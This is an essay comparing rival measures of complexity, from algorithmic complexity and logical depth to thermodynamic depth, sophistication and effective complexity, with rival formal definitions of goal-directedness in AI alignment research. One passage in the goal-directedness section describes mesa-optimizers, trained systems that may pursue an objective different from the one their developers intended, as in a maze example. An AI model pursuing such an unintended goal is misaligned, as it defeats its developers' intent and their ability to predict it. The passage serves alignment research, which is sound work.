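# Rival Measures of Complexity as a Guide to Rival Definitions of Goal-Directedness

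## What a complexity measure is and why it is compared with definitions of goal-directedness

A complexity measure is a rule that assigns a number to an object or a process, meant to represent how complex it is. Since the 1960s, physicists, biologists, computer scientists and engineers have proposed dozens of these measures without agreeing on one as the definition of complexity. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, are now proposing formal definitions of goal-directedness, and these disagree too. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour or structure is organised around bringing about some outcome. Complexity measures have a longer history, which may suggest how the definitions of goal-directedness will develop.

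### Three strings

The simplest objects to measure are bit strings, which are sequences of zeros and ones. Starting with them excludes little, because people can encode a text, a photograph or a list of molecular positions in bits. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 249*, Seth Lloyd, a physicist and professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, uses three strings to explain the problem of measuring complexity. The first is a billion ones in a row. The second records a billion coin flips, with 0 for heads and 1 for tails. The third is the first billion digits of pi, taken here in binary. Which is the most complex?

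If "complex" means hard to describe, a string's complexity is usually measured by the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a universal computer. This length is called algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program. A laptop with unlimited memory is one example. Another is an endless row of cells that follows Rule 110, in which each cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its two neighbours. With the right starting pattern, the row can compute anything a computer can. A one-line program prints the billion ones, and a somewhat longer one, still well under a page, prints the digits of pi. The program for the coin flips almost certainly has to contain the whole list, because there are far too few short programs to cover all the sequences a coin can produce.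 By this measure, then, the coin flips are almost certainly the most complex of the three by a very large margin.

Most people find that result wrong. In *From Complexity to Perplexity*, a sceptical *Scientific American* article on complexity research, Horgan (1995) pointed out that the same criterion ranks the output of typing monkeys above *Finnegans Wake*.

Measuring difficulty of production instead makes pi the most complex of the three strings. The physicist Charles Bennett built a measure on this idea called logical depth, the time needed to compute a string from a program that is shortest or nearly shortest. The ones and the coin flips take roughly one step per digit, since the machine only repeats or copies. Pi takes much more work. The ancient Greek method, which Lloyd uses as his example, traps the circle between a polygon drawn inside it and another drawn outside, then increases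 the number of sides. Each doubling of the sides cuts the error to about a quarter, which gains two binary digits, so a billion digits take some 500 million doublings, each with arithmetic on billion-digit numbers. Modern algorithms do the job in minutes on a desktop computer, but that is still far more work than copying.

Then there is the thought that a complex thing is an organised one. To make this exact, many researchers start from a formula that Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, published in 1948. For a source that emits symbol *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the Shannon entropy is

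H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Shannon entropy is the average number of bits per symbol that the best possible code needs to record a source's output. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per flip. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per flip, so a billion flips compress to roughly 470 million bits. A source that emits only ones has an entropy of zero. Entropy is defined for a source with probabilities, not for a single string, so it is hard to apply to the digits of pi, which don't come from a random source.

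Entropy can be used to measure how much information the parts of a system share. Consider a source that emits either a billion ones or a billion zeros, with equal chances. Each position on its own carries one bit, and so does the whole string, because any position reveals all the rest. Subtracting the entropy of the whole from the summed entropies of the parts gives 999,999,999 bits of shared information. Independent coin flips share none. If "organised" means sharing more information, the string of ones ranks first, though nearly everybody would put it last. Lloyd gives much the same example and concludes that shared information is a symptom of complexity, since a bacterium's metabolism has a great deal of it, but so does a block of identical bits.

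Another reading of "organised" is based on the length of the rule a thing follows and ignores random detail. All three strings then score low, because "all ones" and "the digits of pi" are short rules and the coin flips follow no rule. This fits the physicist Peter Grassberger's view, which *Complexity measures for complex systems and complex objects* takes up, that complexity lies somewhere between uniformity and total randomness.

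### Defining a concept and measuring it

Some of this disagreement is about what the word "complex" should apply to, and some is about what people can measure. A definition settles what a concept covers, but measuring it requires a procedure that somebody can carry out to get a number. Algorithmic complexity, for example, has an exact definition, yet no algorithm can compute it for every string. Shalizi's online notebook *Complexity Measures* (1999) traces this to the halting problem, the result that no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop.

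People who need a number therefore use a proxy, a computable quantity that stands in for one they cannot compute or have not defined. The size of a compressed file is a common proxy for algorithmic complexity. It works well on the billion ones but fails badly on pi. An ordinary compression program finds no statistical pattern in the digits of pi and hardly shrinks the file, so pi appears about as complex as the coin flips, although a program of a few lines would print every digit.

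The opposite problem also occurs, where numbers are easy to get but nobody knows what they measure. Lloyd's example is again the bacterium. A biologist could count the interlocking chemical reactions in its metabolism, or record the level of every chemical in every part of the cell. These methods give enormously different numbers, and Lloyd doubts that the metabolism should be reduced to one number at all.

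### How Lloyd came to collect 31 measures

In 1986 or 1987, when Lloyd was a doctoral student at Rockefeller University, his supervisor, Heinz Pagels, proposed that they find a mathematical measure of complexity, something that Spock in *Star Trek* could read off a hand-held instrument. Lloyd replied that complexity might just be the name for whatever is hard to characterise and measure, in which case the project was hopeless. They went ahead anyway, and Lloyd later spent a month in the MIT library looking up every existing measure. Nearly every field had its own, which worked well within that field. Computer scientists, for instance, count the logical operations and the memory that a program uses, but they had no way to apply those counts to a bacterium.

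Lloyd presented the collected measures in a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems. The title, "31 Measures of Complexity", was a joke about an ice-cream chain with 31 flavours, and Lloyd recalls that there were considerably more measures than that. Horgan repeated the number in 1995, reporting "at least 31" definitions as a sign that the field was in difficulty.

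The published version, *Measures of Complexity* (2001), groups the measures by three questions: how hard the thing is to describe, how hard it is to create, and how organised it is. Entropy and algorithmic complexity measure difficulty of description. Computing time, memory and logical depth measure difficulty of creation. The measures of organisation include what the parts share and how much structure there is to describe. The three strings show why the grouping matters, since a measure can be a good answer to one question and a bad answer to another.

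Lloyd was hopeful that the measures on the list might be unified, as electricity and magnetism were. Before James Clerk Maxwell, physicists studied electric and magnetic forces in separate experiments and thought they were separate things. They later came to see both as aspects of a single electromagnetic field. Lloyd suggested that researchers in different fields have similarly been asking the same few questions about different objects, and that their measures already resemble one another.

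The comparison with electromagnetism makes complexity research look somewhat better than it is. Before Maxwell wrote his equations, experimenters knew that a current deflects a compass needle and that a moving magnet drives a current, so they had good evidence that a single phenomenon lay behind electricity and magnetism. Complexity research has theorems that relate some of its measures to each other, but few laws of that kind. In a notebook last updated in July 2025, Shalizi complains that the measures are almost never related to any other variable, and so aren't part of any theory of when or how things become complex. Shalizi adds that a new measure appears every few months.

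Lloyd has not kept the hope of unification either. He and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann held that capturing all our notions of complexity would take a great many different quantities, though they thought one of these, the length of a highly compressed description of a thing's regularities, came closest to ordinary usage. In his interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Lloyd advises using whichever measure works for you. Others never shared the hope. Rolf Landauer of IBM told Horgan that complexity researchers were looking for a "magic criterion" that does not exist, and the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected the idea of unification to fail.

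### Goal-directedness and why alignment researchers want it defined

A boulder rolling down a hill stops at the first wall it hits, while a dog on its way to a food bowl walks around the wall. Most people would call the dog's behaviour goal-directed and the boulder's not, but would have trouble saying exactly what the difference is. Part of the difficulty is that it is easy to attribute a goal to almost anything. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) observes that one can credit even a rock with the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. A useful definition has to exclude goals like these while still including the dog's. The paper treats goal-directedness as one of several properties that make up agency.

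The question is practical for alignment researchers, because training a neural network to score well on a task does not reveal what the network has come to pursue, if it pursues anything. For example, a program trained in mazes whose exits are always green might learn to head for exits, to head for green things, or to follow a bundle of habits that fits neither description. Nobody could tell these apart in the training mazes. A maze with a red exit and a green wall would expose the difference, but with a powerful system, finding out only then could be harmful. In the literature, a "mesa-optimizer" is a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach an objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) starts from this problem and offers its definition of agency as a tool for analysing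 AI systems.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives the more general reason that goal-directedness is a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI. Some prominent researchers have called for AI systems that are not agents, and a developer who followed that advice would want a way to check that a system is not one. The paper provides a formal measure of goal-directedness and algorithms for computing it.

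Optimization, the pushing of outcomes towards some target, raises the same difficulty. *Defining optimization*, a page from an agent-foundations research wiki, reports that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, though people feel they know one when they see it. The page gives a counterexample similar to the typing monkeys. Putting a cap on a bottle of water sharply reduces the number of places where the water can end up, which sounds like optimization under some natural definitions, but nobody would normally call a bottle cap an optimizer. The wiki lists practical methods of detection as a separate aim from defining optimization, because an exact definition might settle in principle whether a system optimizes without giving anyone a way to check.

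### The argument from complexity

The two subjects overlap in places. In *On Complexity*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Snodgrass that a formal definition of "complex system" was not yet possible because the terms people use for such systems, including "adaptive" and "intelligent", have no precise meanings yet. Adaptivity is also one of the properties that *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* requires of an agent. Some definitions of agency also use complexity measures. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* describes a condition that the algorithmic complexity of an agent's life history must grow in proportion to time. A machine that only flips coins meets this condition, because each flip adds one bit. The oldest complaint about algorithmic complexity, that it rates random sequences as highly complex, therefore applies to this condition too.

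Writers on agency have reached for several comparisons. The essay *We are confused about agency* likens agency to biological life, which has some common principles and a great many different mechanisms. One commenter answers with the case of physicists confused about space and time before Einstein, and expects a better theory to be waiting, so that the exchange repeats the disagreement between Lloyd and Landauer in another field. *Agency is not a natural kind* prefers the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of personal identity, on which identity is a handy summary of other facts that breaks down in unusual cases. The online discussion *on complexity science* comes nearer. One participant passes on Mitchell's remark that everybody in complexity science has their own definition of complexity, and another expects the field to run into some of the theoretical problems of alignment. None of the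 three argues from the many definitions of complexity to the fate of goal-directedness. Set out in steps, that argument would run:

1. Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of complexity, and these rank the same objects differently.
2. After more than half a century the definitions have not converged on one.
3. When independent attempts to define a concept go that long without converging, the concept has no precise core, meaning a single exact definition that independent attempts arrive at and that has the properties people wanted from the concept.
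4. So complexity has no precise core.
5. Goal-directedness resembles complexity in the respects that matter, since its formal definitions are also numerous and also disagree.
6. So goal-directedness has no precise core either.

The historical claims at the start are the safest part of the argument. The argument depends much more on the inference from long disagreement to the absence of a common core, and Lloyd's comparison gives a reason to doubt that inference even to readers who do not share the hope behind it. A physicist in 1800 could have pointed to centuries of separate work on electricity and magnetism and wrongly concluded that nothing exact united them. Extending the argument from complexity to goal-directedness adds another weakness, because the disagreement over goal-directedness is more recent. Kolmogorov's measure of complexity dates from the 1960s and the measure in *Measuring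 Goal-Directedness* from 2024, and a short disagreement is much weaker evidence than a long one.

The conclusion could be true even if the comparison with complexity failed to support it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) holds that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any such measurement reflects only how well a formal model fits the system. Its title repeats a phrase that Horgan used about complexity thirty years earlier, but its argument rests on the assumptions behind behavioural and mechanistic definitions of goal-directedness, and would be equally strong if there were a unified theory of complexity.

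## Measures of description length and of computing time

Researchers who knew each other's work devised some complexity measures because they were unhappy with an earlier one. This matters for the argument from complexity, which counts the many definitions as independent attempts at one concept. Charles Bennett proposed logical depth because algorithmic complexity is highest for random strings. Seth Lloyd and Heinz Pagels then proposed thermodynamic depth, which, like logical depth, concerns how a thing came about, but needs no universal computer. *Measuring Static Complexity* (Goertzel, 1992) discusses the shortcomings of algorithmic complexity and logical depth and suggests further improvements.

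### Algorithmic complexity

Three people arrived at algorithmic complexity separately in the 1960s. According to Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, Ray Solomonoff was interested in induction, Andrei Kolmogorov in information and Gregory Chaitin in randomness. So independent attempts did converge here, though on a concept that is some way from complexity in the everyday sense. The definition is

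C(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}

Here *x* is a finite string of bits, *U* is a universal computer, *p* is a program that makes *U* print *x* and stop, and |*p*| is the length of *p* in bits. The measure assigns each string a number of bits, and the only free choice is *U*.

For long strings this choice makes little difference. Any Lisp program becomes a Python program if you put a Lisp interpreter written in Python in front of it. If the interpreter is *b* bits long, no string's Python complexity exceeds its Lisp complexity by more than *b*. A Python interpreter written in Lisp gives a similar limit in the other direction, so the two measures never differ by more than a constant, however long the string. Bédard points out that this doesn't hold for every universal computer. Some accept programs only in a wasteful notation, such as a row of identical marks, which makes them exponentially longer.

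The constant can also be large. After a talk that Bennett published as *Complexity in the Universe*, a member of the audience asked about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever somebody presses H. Bennett replied that a computer with the genome built in is not a simple computer. He added that even if people perversely made it the standard, complexities measured on it would differ from those measured on a simple machine by at most a constant, roughly the information in the genome. But the genome takes about six billion bits to write out, so this bound is of little use for a string of a billion bits. Murray Gell-Mann, also in the audience, said that anyone interested in short messages should fix the describing language from the start.

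A billion coin flips are very unlikely to have a short program, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹¹ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1 programs that are more than 10 bits shorter than that, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of a given length have a program that saves more than 10 bits, and fewer than 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ have one that saves more than 100. Since a fair coin produces every string with equal probability, the complexity of a billion flips is almost certainly no more than a few dozen bits below a billion.

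A similar argument shows that no program can calculate *C* for every string. It is based on a paradox about the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", which describes that number in 19 syllables. Suppose that a program *M* could calculate the complexity of any string. A second program could then go through all strings in order, run *M* on each, and print the first one whose complexity is above a million bits. If *M* and the other instructions take 10,000 bits, and writing down "a million" takes about 40 more, the second program is roughly 10,040 bits long. Yet it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so *M* cannot exist. A larger *M* would not avoid the contradiction, because one could raise the threshold to a billion or a trillion by adding only a few bits.

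People can still find upper limits on a string's description length. A short program for a string proves that the string isn't random, but there is no general way to prove that a string has no short program. Bennett compares this to science, where things look more random than they are until people fully understand them.

None of this would stop algorithmic complexity from being a good definition of complexity. The more serious problem is that random strings score highest. Bennett's example is a genome, whose algorithmic complexity mostly reflects what is left to chance. Much of the information in it records accidents of evolution that could just as well have gone another way, including the differences of several percent between proteins that do apparently identical jobs in different species. The need to produce a living organism constrains the genome, which makes its algorithmic complexity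 lower than that of a random sequence of the same length.

Algorithmic complexity can also miss structure. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, compare a random string of *n* bits with a list recording whether each program shorter than *n* bits ever stops. The list has 2ⁿ − 1 entries and an extremely complicated structure, but its algorithmic complexity is only about *n*, like that of the random string. To reconstruct the list, one needs only the number of programs that stop, which fits in *n* bits. One runs all the programs side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. Algorithmic complexity ignores the enormous time this takes.

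### Logical depth

Bennett's repair was to count computing time. A later restatement, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), compares a program that prints a string to a theory that explains an observation. If a program is *s* bits longer than necessary, then as an explanation it contains *s* bits of ad hoc assumptions. The shortest program is therefore the most plausible history of how the string arose, and its running time is the number of steps in that history. Bennett wanted to call a string deep when it contains evidence of a long computation.

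Relying on the single shortest program would be fragile, because a program one bit longer might do the same job a million times faster. So the definition includes a significance level *c*, the number of extra bits by which a program may exceed the shortest one and still count. In the version that Antunes and colleagues use,

depth_c(x) = min{time(p) : |p| ≤ C(x) + c and U(p) = x}

where time(*p*) is the number of steps that *p* runs before stopping. A string goes in and a number of steps comes out. There are now two free choices, the computer and the significance level.

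The ones and the coin flips again take about a billion steps each. For the coin flips, this holds only if *c* is at least the difference in length between the program that copies out the whole list and the shortest program. That difference is almost certainly small.

For pi, the copying program is nearly a billion bits longer than the shortest one, so it doesn't count at any reasonable significance level, and the digits have to be calculated. How long this takes depends on *c*. The shortest program for pi probably uses a slow method, since fast methods take more code to write. The depth of pi is that slow method's running time if *c* is a few bits, but it falls a great deal if *c* is several thousand bits, because a fast modern algorithm then also counts. Bennett wrote only that pi's second million digits might be deep, because nobody had ruled out an equally short program that produces them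 faster.

In another sense, pi isn't deep at all. Changing the computer affects running times much more than it affects program lengths. In Bennett's example, one machine needs *t*² + 4*t* + 23 steps for what another does in *t*, which can turn a billion steps into a billion billion. Only differences larger than this are independent of the machine, and the fast algorithms for pi take far fewer steps than the square of the number of digits. Antunes and colleagues therefore class all efficiently computable strings as non-deep, along with the random ones. By their standard all three strings are shallow. A much better example of a deep object is the list of which programs stop, because the short program that produces it has to run until the slowest of those that stop has finished.

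Bennett also proved, without relying on any open conjecture, that deep strings exist. If a universal computer runs random programs and stops each one after 2ᴺ steps, some strings of *N* bits will come out with a probability below 2^(−N/2), because there are too many strings for all of them to be more likely than that. The instruction "find the first such string and print it" is short, so this string has a short program, but almost no quick program prints it. Running that short program would take time doubly exponential in *N*, which Bennett concedes is far beyond anything physical. Proving that some natural process produces deep results is harder, because it requires ruling out every equally simple and faster way of getting the same result.

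### The slow growth law

A flask of sterile nutrient solution can sit on a shelf for years without turning into bacteria, but if a single bacterium is added, the flask is soon full of them. Thermodynamics doesn't explain why the unseeded flask stays sterile. A bacterial culture has less free energy than the nutrients, so the second law allows the change with or without the added bacterium. Bennett suggested that a different law prevents complexity from increasing quickly but lets it build up slowly, as it did over the billions of years in which life evolved. The example also suggests that complexity doesn't add up the way energy does. One bacterium seems far more complex than none, but a flask full of them seems only slightly more complex than one.

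Bennett called this the slow growth law and proved that logical depth obeys it. A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. The proof is easiest to follow with Bennett's own definition, which calls a string deep if every quick program for it is padded, meaning that the program can be compressed by many bits. If *x* is shallow, it has a quick program *p* with little padding. If a short, quick routine turns *x* into *y*, then running *p* followed by the routine prints *y* quickly. This combined program also has little padding, because a much shorter description of it would give a much shorter description of *p*. So *y* is shallow too. If the routine uses coin flips, one can write the flips into the program. Typical flips contain no padding, so only a very unlikely run of flips could make *y* deep.

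Like the other guarantees about depth, the law holds only up to a polynomial in the running time and small corrections to the significance level. Two shallow objects can also make a deep one if they are already correlated in the right way. Take a deep string *x* and a random string *r* of the same length, and let *y* have a 1 wherever *x* and *r* differ and a 0 elsewhere. Both *r* and *y* look like coin flips and are almost certainly shallow, but together they are deep because comparing them gives back *x*.

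In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett wrote that any definition of organised complexity without slow growth would seem problematic. He had used this requirement to compare candidate definitions in papers including *How to Define Complexity in Physics, and Why* and *Complexity in the Universe*. Several candidates fail for simpler reasons. Complexity can't be the ability to grow, reproduce or adapt, because a dead body, a book and a fossil are complex and do none of these. It can't be free energy, because a vat of nitroglycerine has more of it than a human body. Nor can it be the ability to carry out any computation, because even a single particle bouncing around a suitably shaped box has that ability before it has computed anything.

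The requirement that complexity grow only slowly decides the closer cases. Bennett treats the information that distant parts of an object share as a serious candidate for a measure of complexity. Two cells from opposite ends of an animal share at least a hundred million bits, because both carry the same genome with the same accidents in it, while systems at thermal equilibrium share very little over long distances. But shattering a piece of glass with a hammer creates a large amount of shared information in an instant, because every random crack leaves two matching surfaces that each contain information about the other. Copying random, meaningless DNA and stirring it has the same effect. Self-similarity, where parts of a thing resemble the whole, also fails the requirement, because simple rules can produce it quickly.

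The weak point in this survey is that Bennett chose the test. Logical depth provably grows slowly, but the claim that complexity itself grows slowly rests on cases like the flask. Bennett was asking what increases when matter organises itself, and he said that the measures he rejected may suit other purposes. For example, someone who wants to know how closely a system's parts are connected has no reason to reject a measure because a hammer can raise it.

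Depth also gives odd results. An old rock may be shallow, because a computer could simulate its long and uneventful history quickly. A beer-can pull-tab that Bennett found outside the conference hotel is very deep, because nobody would expect one to exist without a long evolution behind it. Bennett thought it probably made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilisation that produced the beer. Lloyd asked whether the tab was as complex as that civilisation. Bennett answered that this depends partly on the computer. A serial machine simulates one thing at a time, so a civilisation with more going on takes longer. A parallel machine simulates everything at once, so the other things a beer-drinking civilisation would plausibly produce add no time.

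In *Natural Complexity, Computational Complexity and Depth* (2011), the physicist Jon Machta based a separate measure, parallel depth, on the parallel machine. A single processor needs about a billion steps to add a billion numbers, but enough processors adding them in pairs need only about 30 rounds. Parallel depth is the smallest number of such rounds needed to turn random numbers into a typical state of a system. A system of independent parts has the parallel depth of its deepest part. Lower limits on parallel depth are also hard to prove. In one well-studied process, particles wander in one at a time and stick, forming branching clusters. Simulating those steps is almost certainly hard to speed up with more processors, but there may be another, quicker way to produce the same kind of cluster, and Machta had no tools to rule this out.

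### Thermodynamic depth

Lloyd and Pagels published their measure, thermodynamic depth, in 1988. Like Bennett, they thought that complexity depends on how a thing came to exist, and they said their measure captures "how hard it is to put something together". It uses probabilities where Bennett's uses programs. In *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States*, Crutchfield and Shalizi (1998) explain why this was attractive. Measures based on universal computers are uncomputable, and it is doubtful that everything in nature is a digital computer, whereas thermodynamic depth was supposed to be calculable from experiments.

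It is the amount of information needed to say which path a system took to its present state. If there is only one possible path, the depth is zero, and if there are eight equally likely ones, it is three bits. For a system observed at *n* successive times,

D(s) = H(S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁ | Sₙ = s)

where *S₁* to *Sₙ* are the system's states at those times and *H* is Shannon entropy, calculated here with the probabilities that apply once one knows the present state is *s*. What goes in is a process, its probabilities and a list of the large-scale states that an observer distinguishes. What comes out is a number of bits. Both the list of states and the starting time are free choices. Shalizi's notebook *Complexity Measures* remarks that to get the full depth one would have to go back to the beginning of time.

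Lloyd and Pagels argued that salt crystals and gases at equilibrium are thermodynamically shallow and that self-assembling protein complexes are deep. Thermodynamic depth seems similar to logical depth, but the two can differ for the same object. Bennett expected an igneous rock to have a large thermodynamic depth, because so much energy dissipated while it formed, and a small logical depth, because a short computation could skip most of that history.

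Crutchfield and Shalizi raised two objections. The first is that thermodynamic depth measures randomness. Averaged over present states, the depth is H(S₁, …, Sₙ) − H(Sₙ). Making the history one step longer adds the entropy of one more state, given all the others, and in the long run this is the number of random bits the process generates per step. A process that jumps at random among three states, with equal chances each time, gains log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, at every step, although Lloyd and Pagels had written that the depth of a completely random process is zero. If heads and tails are the states, a billion coin flips have a depth of 999,999,999 bits, while a source that emits only ones has a depth of zero. So on this choice of states, thermodynamic depth ranks the coin flips highest again, the result logical depth was meant to avoid.

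The second objection is that depth depends on the list of states, which explains how Lloyd and Pagels could have reached a different conclusion. Crutchfield and Shalizi show that changing the list can give any value from zero upwards. If an observer counts heads and tails as the same state, the coin flips have no depth. If an observer pretends there are 1,024 kinds of "one", all equally likely at each step, the string of ones gains 10 bits per step and becomes far deeper than the coin flips. Lloyd and Pagels chose sensible states in their examples and sometimes explained why, but gave no general rule for choosing. Always taking the list with the smallest depth doesn't work, because lumping everything into one state always gives zero.

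The problem also comes up in real measurements. In one of Crutchfield and Shalizi's examples, a number between 0 and 1 changes at each step from *x* to 4*x*(1 − *x*), and an instrument records only whether it is above or below a threshold. With the threshold at about 0.85, a model of the readings has three hidden states, which gain one bit of depth per step, although the readings gain only about 0.81 bits. With the same equation and a better threshold, the model has a single state and no depth.

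A defender of thermodynamic depth could answer that ordinary entropy also depends on coarse-graining, the choice of which details of a system to describe and which to ignore, and physicists use it without trouble. Wojciech Zurek made a related point in the discussion of Bennett's talk: observers who can communicate easily will agree on which coarse-grainings are simple, and so will nearly agree about entropy. This helps against deliberately silly lists of states, such as the 1,024 kinds of "one". But it doesn't solve the problem for thermodynamic depth, because the simplest description of all has only one state, and heads and tails are already a simple way to describe a coin. In 1988 Rolf Landauer, who was usually scathing about complexity measures, had raised similar concerns about the choice of states, but still called the proposal "not conspicuously vacuous".

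Crutchfield and Shalizi offered another repair. They group together all the pasts that lead to the same predictions about the future, call each group a causal state, and calculate depth from those states. Past flips of a fair coin don't help predict the next one, so the coin has a single causal state and its depth is zero, as Lloyd and Pagels had wanted. They also proved that no other set of states that predicts equally well makes depth grow more slowly. This removes the arbitrary choice, but only by requiring the states to predict well, which was not part of the original idea of how hard something is to put together.

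## Measures of regularity alone, and the theorems that tie them to depth

Logical depth counts computing time, which keeps random strings from ranking highest. In the early 1970s Andrei Kolmogorov found another way to do this, by counting bits but leaving out those that record random detail. Moshe Koppel, and then Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd, later worked out versions of the same idea. Mathematicians have since proved that these versions nearly agree, and that logical depth agrees with them if running time is measured on a very unusual scale.

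### Two-part descriptions

*Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) explains the idea with a biased coin. Suppose a coin lands heads one time in ten, and 1,000 flips give a string with exactly 100 ones. One can describe this string by giving a model, which is a set of strings with the same regularities, and then the string's position in an ordered list of that set. Here the model is the set of all 1,000-bit strings with 100 ones. The numbers 1,000 and 100 each fit into 10 bits, so the model takes about 20 bits. The set contains about 2⁴⁶⁴ strings, so the position takes about 464 bits.

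The whole description comes to about 484 bits, of which only about 20 concern the string's structure. Almost no string with 100 ones has a much shorter description, for the same reason that few sequences of coin flips have short programs.

Other models fit the same string:

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits to pick out the string | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000-bit strings | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
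| Those with 100 ones | 20 | 464 | 484 |
| One of 2¹⁰⁰ equal blocks of that list | 120 | 364 | 484 |
| The string alone | 484 | 0 | 484 |

Using the set of all 1,000-bit strings as the model makes the description more than 500 bits too long, because that set does not reflect the shortage of ones. Cutting the list into blocks adds one bit to the model for every bit it saves in the rest of the description, so it only moves random detail into the model. Using the string alone as the model moves all the random detail into it. Kolmogorov considered only models that give a total description length close to the shortest possible, and chose the simplest of these.

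This also explains why "a fair coin, flipped 1,000 times" is a good model of most strings, although it doesn't compress them. The model is very simple, and no other description of those strings would be much shorter.

Kolmogorov expressed the trade-off as a curve, now known as the structure function:

h_x(k) = min{log₂|S| : x ∈ S and C(S) ≤ k}

Here *S* is a finite set of strings, |*S*| is the number of strings in it, and C(*S*) is the length of the shortest program that lists them all and stops. The function gives the number of bits still needed to pick out *x* when the model is described in at most *k* bits. For the string with 100 ones, it is about 1,000 at *k* = 10 and 464 at *k* = 20, then falls by one bit for each extra bit of *k*, reaching zero at 484. Kolmogorov called a string with no short description random in a "negative" sense. To be random in a positive sense, a string must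 also have a curve that reaches that steady decline early, as this one does.

Kolmogorov published only a few lines about this, in the abstract of a 1974 talk in Moscow. A photograph of a 1973 talk in Tallinn also shows the formula on the blackboard. Nikolay Vereshchagin and Paul Vitányi, who worked out much of the theory in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* (2004), had to rely on oral history for the rest.

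### Sophistication

Koppel introduced the term "sophistication" in the 1980s. It was meant to be the least planning that must have gone into a string or, if some unknown source is broadcasting the string, "the minimal amount of intelligence we must attribute to that source". Koppel's models were programs rather than sets. In the simplified version that Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow later gave, and that Antunes and colleagues use,

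soph_c(x) = min{|p| : U(p, d) is defined for every d, and some d has U(p, d) = x and |p| + |d| ≤ C(x) + c}

The program *p* encodes the regularities and the data *d* supplies the random details. As with logical depth, *c* is the significance level. The measure takes a string and returns a number of bits.

The definition must require *p* to stop on every input. Otherwise, *p* could be a short, fixed interpreter that runs its data as a program. The shortest program for *x* could then serve as *d*, and every string would have almost no sophistication. An interpreter doesn't meet this requirement, because it runs forever when its data is a program that never stops.

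A billion coin flips have very low sophistication, because *p* can be a short program that prints the data. The billion ones and the digits of pi also score low, since their whole descriptions are short and sophistication cannot exceed C(x) + c.

In *Meaningful Information* (2006), Vitányi showed that sophistication is nearly the same whether the models are finite sets, probability distributions or programs that always stop. The test for a good model also makes little difference. Instead of asking for a short total description, one could ask only that *x* be a typical member of the set, meaning that, given the set, *x* has no description much shorter than its position in a list of the members. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that the two requirements give nearly the same curve, up to terms that grow with the logarithm of the string's length, although *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity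 in Closed Systems* (2014) notes that the weaker requirement might at first seem to give a much smaller value.

### Effective complexity

Gell-Mann and Lloyd came to their measure from physics. They used a quantity inspired by work on Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. The quantity is the length of a probability distribution's description plus the distribution's Shannon entropy. In the notation of Antunes and colleagues, effective complexity is

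EC_c(x) = min{C(P) : C(P) + H(P) ≤ C(x) + c and log₂(1/P(x)) ≤ H(P) + c}

where *P* is a probability distribution over strings, C(*P*) is the length of the shortest program that computes it, and H(*P*) is its entropy. The condition on C(P) + H(P) keeps the total close to the shortest description of *x*. The other condition requires *x* to be a typical outcome of *P*. Without it, a distribution that almost always produces 1,000 zeros would pass as a model of nearly any 1,000-bit string, because it is short to state and has hardly any entropy.

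For the string with 100 ones, *P* can be 1,000 flips of the biased coin. *P* takes about 20 bits to state and has an entropy of 469 bits. The string has probability 2⁻⁴⁶⁹ under *P*, which is exactly the probability of a typical string. So the string's effective complexity is about 20 bits, like its sophistication.

Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, turned Gell-Mann and Lloyd's proposal into a precise definition. They required the program for *P* to also supply its entropy, because some computable distributions have an entropy that no program can compute. They then proved that random strings of length *n* have an effective complexity of at most about log₂ *n* bits, which is around 30 for a billion coin flips.

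The main objection to effective complexity is that somebody has to decide which regularities count. Céspedes and Fuentes (2019), in *Effective complexity*, discuss the philosopher James McAllister's 2003 version of this objection. McAllister argued that an object has no unique set of relevant regularities and therefore no unique effective complexity. He concluded that algorithmic complexity is the better measure of information. For instance, a century of hourly temperatures contains a daily cycle, a yearly cycle and perhaps a slow warming, and a researcher interested in one of these may treat the others as noise.

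The formal definition leaves less freedom than this suggests. Suppose that stating the yearly cycle takes 100 bits and shortens the rest of the description by 10,000. A description that ignores the cycle is then 9,900 bits longer than necessary, and its model doesn't count unless *c* is at least 9,900. So with a small *c*, researchers can't leave out a regularity merely because it doesn't interest them.

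But they can add regularities. Gell-Mann and Lloyd allowed extra constraints on *P*, which can raise the effective complexity but not lower it. Ay and colleagues give the example of a scientist who wants to explain the present state of the universe and finds it important that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, is about 1/137. This scientist accepts only distributions whose average value for the constant is close to that, and so tends to find a higher effective complexity than a colleague who considers the value an accident.

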